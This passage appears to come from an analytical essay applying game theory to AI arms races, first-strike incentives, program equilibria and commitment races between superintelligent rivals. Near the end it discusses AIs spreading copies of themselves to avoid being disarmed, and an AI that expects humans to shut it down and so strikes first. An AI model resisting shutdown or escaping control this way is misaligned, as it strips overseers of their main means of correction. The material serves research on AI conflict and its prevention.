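The cost of catastrophe matters to a state's choice if the state can make catastrophe less likely by holding back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing to make their AI safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A pausing state can still win if it is far enough ahead. C is the cost of catastrophe, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.

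The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race that the stronger side usually wins. Racing while the other side pauses is worth 0.15 on the scale that measures the lead.

| Size of the lead | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both race | both race or both pause | both race or both pause |
| 0.1 | both race | both race | both pause |
| 0.2 | both race | leader pauses, laggard races | both pause |
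| 0.5 | leader pauses, laggard races | leader pauses, laggard races | both pause |

Roussel and colleagues use "preemption" for cases in which both states race and no other outcome is stable. They find that it prevails when the two states are close, although at C = 2 a small lead is worse than no lead. With a lead of 0.1, the laggard can overtake a leader that pauses, so it races, and the leader has to race too. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can pause and still be fairly sure of winning.

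If C is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest, which cannot happen in Tan's race because the rival always deploys. Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C are rising and point to expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are good evidence of concern, but they don't show that any government would give up a lead.

States cannot attack in their model, but its results suggest which state might want to. At C = 2 and a lead of 0.2, if the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing. This gives the leader a reason to sabotage the laggard, although most discussions of MAIM expect the threat to come from the state that is behind. Where both racing and pausing are stable, a believable threat to stop any state that raced could make it safer for both to pause, if each could verify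 that the other had paused.

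## Judging whether superintelligent rivals would escape the problem

If the United States and China both built superintelligence, they might let it decide whether to attack. Such systems would probably misread far fewer signals than the advisers of Kennedy and Khrushchev did. But the players in Schelling's model reasoned without error and still attacked when the risk of being attacked was too high for the forces they had, so superintelligent rivals would need more than better reasoning to escape the problem.

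### What better reasoning changes

In Schelling's model, waiting is the best choice when the background risk of attack, P, is below 1 − h. Suppose that handing decisions to superintelligence lowers P from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

| h | Waiting is best while P is below | At a 5% risk | At a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | wait | wait |
| 0.97 | 3% | attack | wait |
| 0.995 | 0.5% | attack | attack |

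Better reasoning prevents an attack when h is 0.97, but not when h is 0.995. In the second case, attacking is worth 0.985 and waiting is worth 0.980, so even rivals who calculate flawlessly would go to war.

Intelligence also lowers only some parts of P. A superintelligence would be less likely to panic or to mistake a faulty chip for a missile attack, but it would still depend on sensors and launchers that can fail. It might not prefer peace either. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) point out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that training could favour spite. If developers keep whichever systems do best relative to their opponents, a system can benefit by giving up some of its own score to reduce another's.

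A little spite is enough to change the choice. Suppose h is 0.95 and an AI counts every point its rival loses as a tenth of a point gained. A successful surprise attack leaves the rival 1.95 points worse off than peace, so the AI values the attack at 0.95 + 0.195 = 1.145. That is better than peace, so the AI would attack even if it were sure the rival would wait.

The first-strike advantage depends mainly on the forces, and greater intelligence alone does not protect bombers. A more intelligent decision-maker could design better shelters, but those take time to build, while a better plan for using existing missiles might be ready at once. If so, h would rise at first and fall only once the shelters were built.

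### Knowing what the other side knows

Two reliable systems can still attack each other if neither can show that it is reliable. Suppose each would attack by mistake only 0.1 per cent of the time, and h is 0.995, which puts the threshold for attacking at 0.5 per cent. Both could safely wait if they knew this about each other. But neither can inspect the other, and each thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden defect that would make it attack one time in five. Each then puts the risk of being attacked at 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1 per cent. This is above the threshold, so both attack, although each has reasoned correctly from what it knows.

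A secret inspection would not help. If A examines B and finds no defect, A's estimate of the risk falls to 0.1 per cent. But B still sees a risk of 1.1 per cent and is about to attack, and A can work this out, so A attacks too. Even if both have secretly examined each other, A has to judge whether B has done so, and a 1 per cent doubt is enough to justify an attack. Each side needs to know that the other is reliable, that the other knows the same about it, and so on. Game theorists call this *common knowledge*, and neither side can produce it alone, however intelligent it is.

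Superior reasoning could even make things worse. Human leaders would probably not follow the long chain of reasoning that leads to war in a global game. A superintelligence could follow it, and then even an h of 0.9 would not be safe.

### Kreps's case for clarity

Kreps thinks advanced AI could supply some of this shared knowledge. In a chapter of her volume with colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous period comes before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and plan across many fields, because no government will be sure how far its rivals have got. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

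Once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side. They would need to agree on common assumptions and testing methods, but would not have to share their systems. Kreps thinks the uniformity that people often complain about in AI writing and art would be useful here. If American and Chinese systems made similar forecasts, leaders on both sides would enter a crisis with the same idea of where each move might lead.

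This would reduce the part of P that comes from misreading the other side. But if both systems correctly find that h is 0.995 and the risk is 1 per cent, their shared forecast gives both governments a reason to attack. Kreps's argument is strongest where the forces are already fairly safe and the danger comes from misunderstanding.

More information can also hurt the side it is meant to help, as *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves for some games. In one of its examples, an AI adviser knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can reveal this to a possible attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two are equally likely and that the attacker strikes only if it is at least 60 per cent sure the defender is weak. Without the adviser, the attacker never strikes. With the adviser, the attacker strikes half the time, because the adviser has an incentive to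 prove that a strong defender is strong, so its silence reveals a weak one. The defender would do better if the adviser could commit to saying nothing.

Kreps accepts that transparency creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that opens its AI programme may fall behind one that does not. She assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage, in the same volume, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short, but governments will have little time to build shared tools.

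### Programs that read each other

An AI might be able to reassure a rival in a way that Cold War leaders could not, because it could in principle let the rival read its decision procedure. Game theorists study this by having each side submit a program that reads the other side's code and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither side would do better by replacing only its own. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of gaining by a conditional commitment to a 1956 paper by Schelling.

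Consider the worst case in Schelling's model, with h at 1.2, where ordinary players attack whatever they expect of each other. B submits a program that waits if A's program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. A can then choose among these programs:

| A's program | A's action | B's action | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as B's | waits | waits | 1 |
| Always attack | attacks | attacks | 0 |
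| Always wait | waits | attacks | −1.2 |

A does best by submitting the same program, as does B, so peace is now an equilibrium. A can no longer earn the reward for surprise by attacking, because B can read A's decision before A carries it out.

This also removes the pressure to strike first that a small background risk creates. With h at 0.995 and a 1 per cent chance that B attacks by accident, a surprise attack was slightly better for A than waiting. If B can read A's program first, an attack is worth 0 to A, so A waits and accepts the 1 per cent risk.

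Letting rivals read each other's code makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any equilibrium of the original game in which players choose definite actions is also a program equilibrium. Two programs that always attack are therefore still in equilibrium, since neither side gains by changing its program alone.

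*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that the matching rule is also brittle, because it requires both systems to have exactly the same code. An American and a Chinese system that both followed the rule could attack each other just because their programmers had given a variable different names.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) used programs that prove facts about each other to avoid this weakness. In the strike-or-wait game, such a program attacks unless it can prove that the other will wait. The reasoning seems circular when two of them meet, since each waits only if it has proved that the other waits. A result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem breaks the circle. It says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. The steps are:

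1. Take the statement "both programs wait".
2. If a proof of it existed, both programs would find it and wait, which would make the statement true.
3. The programs can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem a proof of the statement exists.
4. Both programs find the proof and wait.

This works for real programs if they are allowed to search for long enough proofs. Duclaux and colleagues checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They also considered a trusting program, which waits unless it can prove that the other will attack. They proved that when the suspicious program meets the trusting one, it attacks while the trusting one waits, because it cannot prove in time that its rival will not attack. Their proof is about cooperating and defecting, but it does not use the payoffs, so it also covers waiting and attacking. Connecting a program that attacks whenever a proof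 fails to nuclear weapons would be frightening, because an ordinary software bug could make the proof fail.

Simulation could be more practical for systems too complicated for proofs, as neural networks may well be. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates (here, waits) with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If that probability is 5 per cent, two such programs simulate each other through about 20 levels on average before one waits, and each level above then copies that choice. A program that always attacks can exploit the 5 per cent of cases in which its rival waits without simulating it, but at h = 1.2 this is worth only 0.06 on average. With three rivals, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

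Language models have already played simple games of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote Python programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and some of the programs analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, such experiments have produced both cooperation and deception. The experiments are evidence that AI systems can use each other's code, but the researchers made sure that the code each model read was the code that ran.

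### Checking the code and the forces

A program equilibrium is useless if A shows B one program and runs another. Duclaux and colleagues consider the general case, in which each side can always substitute a program that takes any action it likes and that the other side cannot distinguish from the original. They prove that the definite outcomes possible in equilibrium are then exactly those of the original game. The only such outcome is war at h = 1.2, while peace and mutual attack are both possible at h = 0.9.

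Hidden forces cause the same problem even if the code is genuine. If B keeps 50 missiles under a separate command, B's program can wait, as its code specifies, while that command launches the missiles.

Discouraging a rival from cheating may take only modest inspection. At h = 1.2, inspectors need to catch more than one in six hidden attacks, the same rate that warning systems had to reach. Reassuring a frightened rival can be harder, for example when h is 0.995 and A sees a 2 per cent chance that B has a hidden attack force.

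| Chance that inspectors would find a hidden force | Remaining risk if they find nothing | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 2% | attack |
| 50% | 1% | attack |
| 90% | 0.2% | wait |

If h were 0.9, A could have waited without any inspection. Better-protected forces therefore reduce the need to look inside the other side's computers.

Testing an AI from outside may not be enough. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter bad behaviour only if a system cannot distinguish them from real situations, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at that. Reading its code would require understanding what billions of numbers do. In the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires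 military systems to have distinctive hardware or markings.

Inspectors who see those secrets may use them. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes this as a basic commitment problem, because parties cannot credibly promise not to exploit information once they have it. Clifton and colleagues think AI systems might solve it by copying themselves. The copies would examine each other and report only what was needed to reach a bargain. The two sides could then delete the copies, whereas a human inspector cannot forget where a silo is. But both sides would first need a computer they trusted and a way to confirm that each copy was faithful.

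### Binding treaties and commitment races

AI that could prove what it would do might also make treaties binding. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help countries monitor arms control and make commitments they could not break. Clifton and colleagues describe two AI systems building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI might change its own goals to make its promises and threats believable, provided others could partly observe those goals.

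Such promises could remove the motive for a preventive war. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because its rival cannot credibly promise to be generous later. A rival run by a verifiable AI could perhaps make that promise credible. But nobody has built such a system, and it would also need to be able to stop every weapon the treaty covered.

The same technology would make threats more credible. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about consequences have a strong reason to commit before their rivals do. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to throw away the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve. If both throw away their wheels at once, they crash. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They differ slightly on which demands are fair,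 so when they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. The payoffs below assume that a clash destroys everything, that a flexible side gives way to a locked one, and that two flexible sides share equally.

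| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

A should lock in its demand if it thinks the chance that B has done the same is below 20 per cent. In one equilibrium each side locks in 20 per cent of the time, so even perfect reasoners could both lock in, and therefore fight, in 4 per cent of disputes. They would avoid this if one side always gave way, but each would prefer the other to do so.

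According to the agenda, an AI may refuse to promise that it will withdraw its demand after a clash, even though such a promise might seem to solve the problem. This is because a rival who knew that the AI would back down could safely demand more.

It is unclear how serious commitment races would be. Kokotajlo was not certain that they were a big problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that a superintelligence could avoid being influenced by its rival if it committed itself before simulating that rival. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the weaker claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap in demands from ending in disaster. The 4 per cent figure also depends on both sides having correct expectations. A 2026 post summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page rejects the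 assumption that agents play an equilibrium, in favour of starting from what each side might believe. On that view the risk could be much higher or lower.

The center hopes to limit the damage with *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how the sides bargain that leave them all better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, each program could contain a clause that replaces war with a milder outcome if the programs' demands clash and the other program has the same clause. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains a proof that sufficiently transparent agents can each have a reason to adopt such a clause. The clause would guarantee each agent at least its least preferred peaceful deal, which is 40 in the table. The proof depends on assumptions that the center is still trying to relax.

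The drawback of the clause is that a milder clash makes high demands safer. If a clash is worth 40 to each side, A never does worse by locking in 60. Both sides would then lock in and get 40 each, when sharing equally would have given them 50 each. That outcome is far better than destroying everything, but a side that expected the clause to encourage higher demands might refuse it.

### Whether many copies are harder to disarm

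A superintelligence in a few data centres is vulnerable in much the same way as bombers on a few airfields. If it runs in three centres and an attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all three is 73 per cent. If it has working copies at 100 sites, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 0.003 per cent. Rendall and colleagues think it could easily spread copies of itself over the internet, as computer viruses do.

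But identical copies share the same flaws, so an attacker who knew of a flaw that disables the software could disable every copy. A shared error similarly undermined Wohlstetter's calculation about ten missiles and one shelter. A surviving copy must also be able to retaliate. A copy hidden on an office computer doesn't deter anyone unless it can reach weapons or do serious damage in some other way.

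Spreading out the power to launch would make accidents and cheating more likely. Suppose 1,000 copies can each start an attack, and each has a 0.01 per cent chance of being faulty or secretly altered. The chance that at least one is faulty or altered is about 10 per cent, which is nearly all the risk a rival could accept even at h = 0.9. It would be safer to spread the copies widely but require several to agree before any attack.

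Dispersal looks worse when one of the rivals is human. Rendall and colleagues describe a case in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Both may then want to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks such conflicts are especially prone to failures of information and commitment, partly because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or understand how it works. An AI that had already spread would have less reason to strike before people could switch it off, but people would have lost their main way of stopping it. Schelling's advice to protect a rival's forces is much harder to accept when nobody can check what the rival wants.

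### Two answers and what they need

Superintelligent rivals would still face the problem if a surprise attack could disarm one of them and neither could prove that it would not strike first. This seems most likely soon after such systems appear. Clifton and colleagues warn that AI may be able to start destructive wars well before it can examine a rival's workings or build a transparent successor. A system that took the time to make itself transparent might fall behind one that did not. Even mature systems might be so complex that rivals could predict their actions only by running simulations that require a lot of computation.

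Superintelligent rivals would escape the problem if each could verify the other's decision procedure, those procedures controlled all their forces, and both knew the checks had succeeded. They would also have to settle on peace instead of mutual attack before committing to incompatible demands. Some of the results supporting this conclusion are stronger than others.

| Claim | Status | Main premise |
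|---|---|---|
| A 1% risk makes attack the best choice at h = 0.995 | Theorem | Schelling's payoffs |
| Readable programs can keep the peace even at h = 1.2 | Theorem | The code shown is the code that runs |
| Mutual attack can still be an equilibrium | Theorem | Each side can submit a program that always attacks |
| Dispersed copies are harder to disarm | Analogy with dispersed bombers | The copies can retaliate and do not share a fatal flaw |
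| Superintelligent rivals would race to commit | Analogy with chicken | Each can bind itself before seeing the other's commitment |
| Shared forecasts would calm crises | Conjecture | The danger comes mainly from misunderstanding |
| AI could make treaties binding | Conjecture | The treaty system can stop every weapon it covers |

Making each AI loyal to its own government would not be enough, because two loyal systems can still fail to reach a bargain. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that it is not safe to leave this problem to the AI systems, and that developers are better placed to coordinate than their systems will be. Developers could make those systems compatible from the start.

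Governments could also protect their retaliatory forces before handing over any decisions, so that superintelligent rivals could safely wait even if they could not read each other's code.
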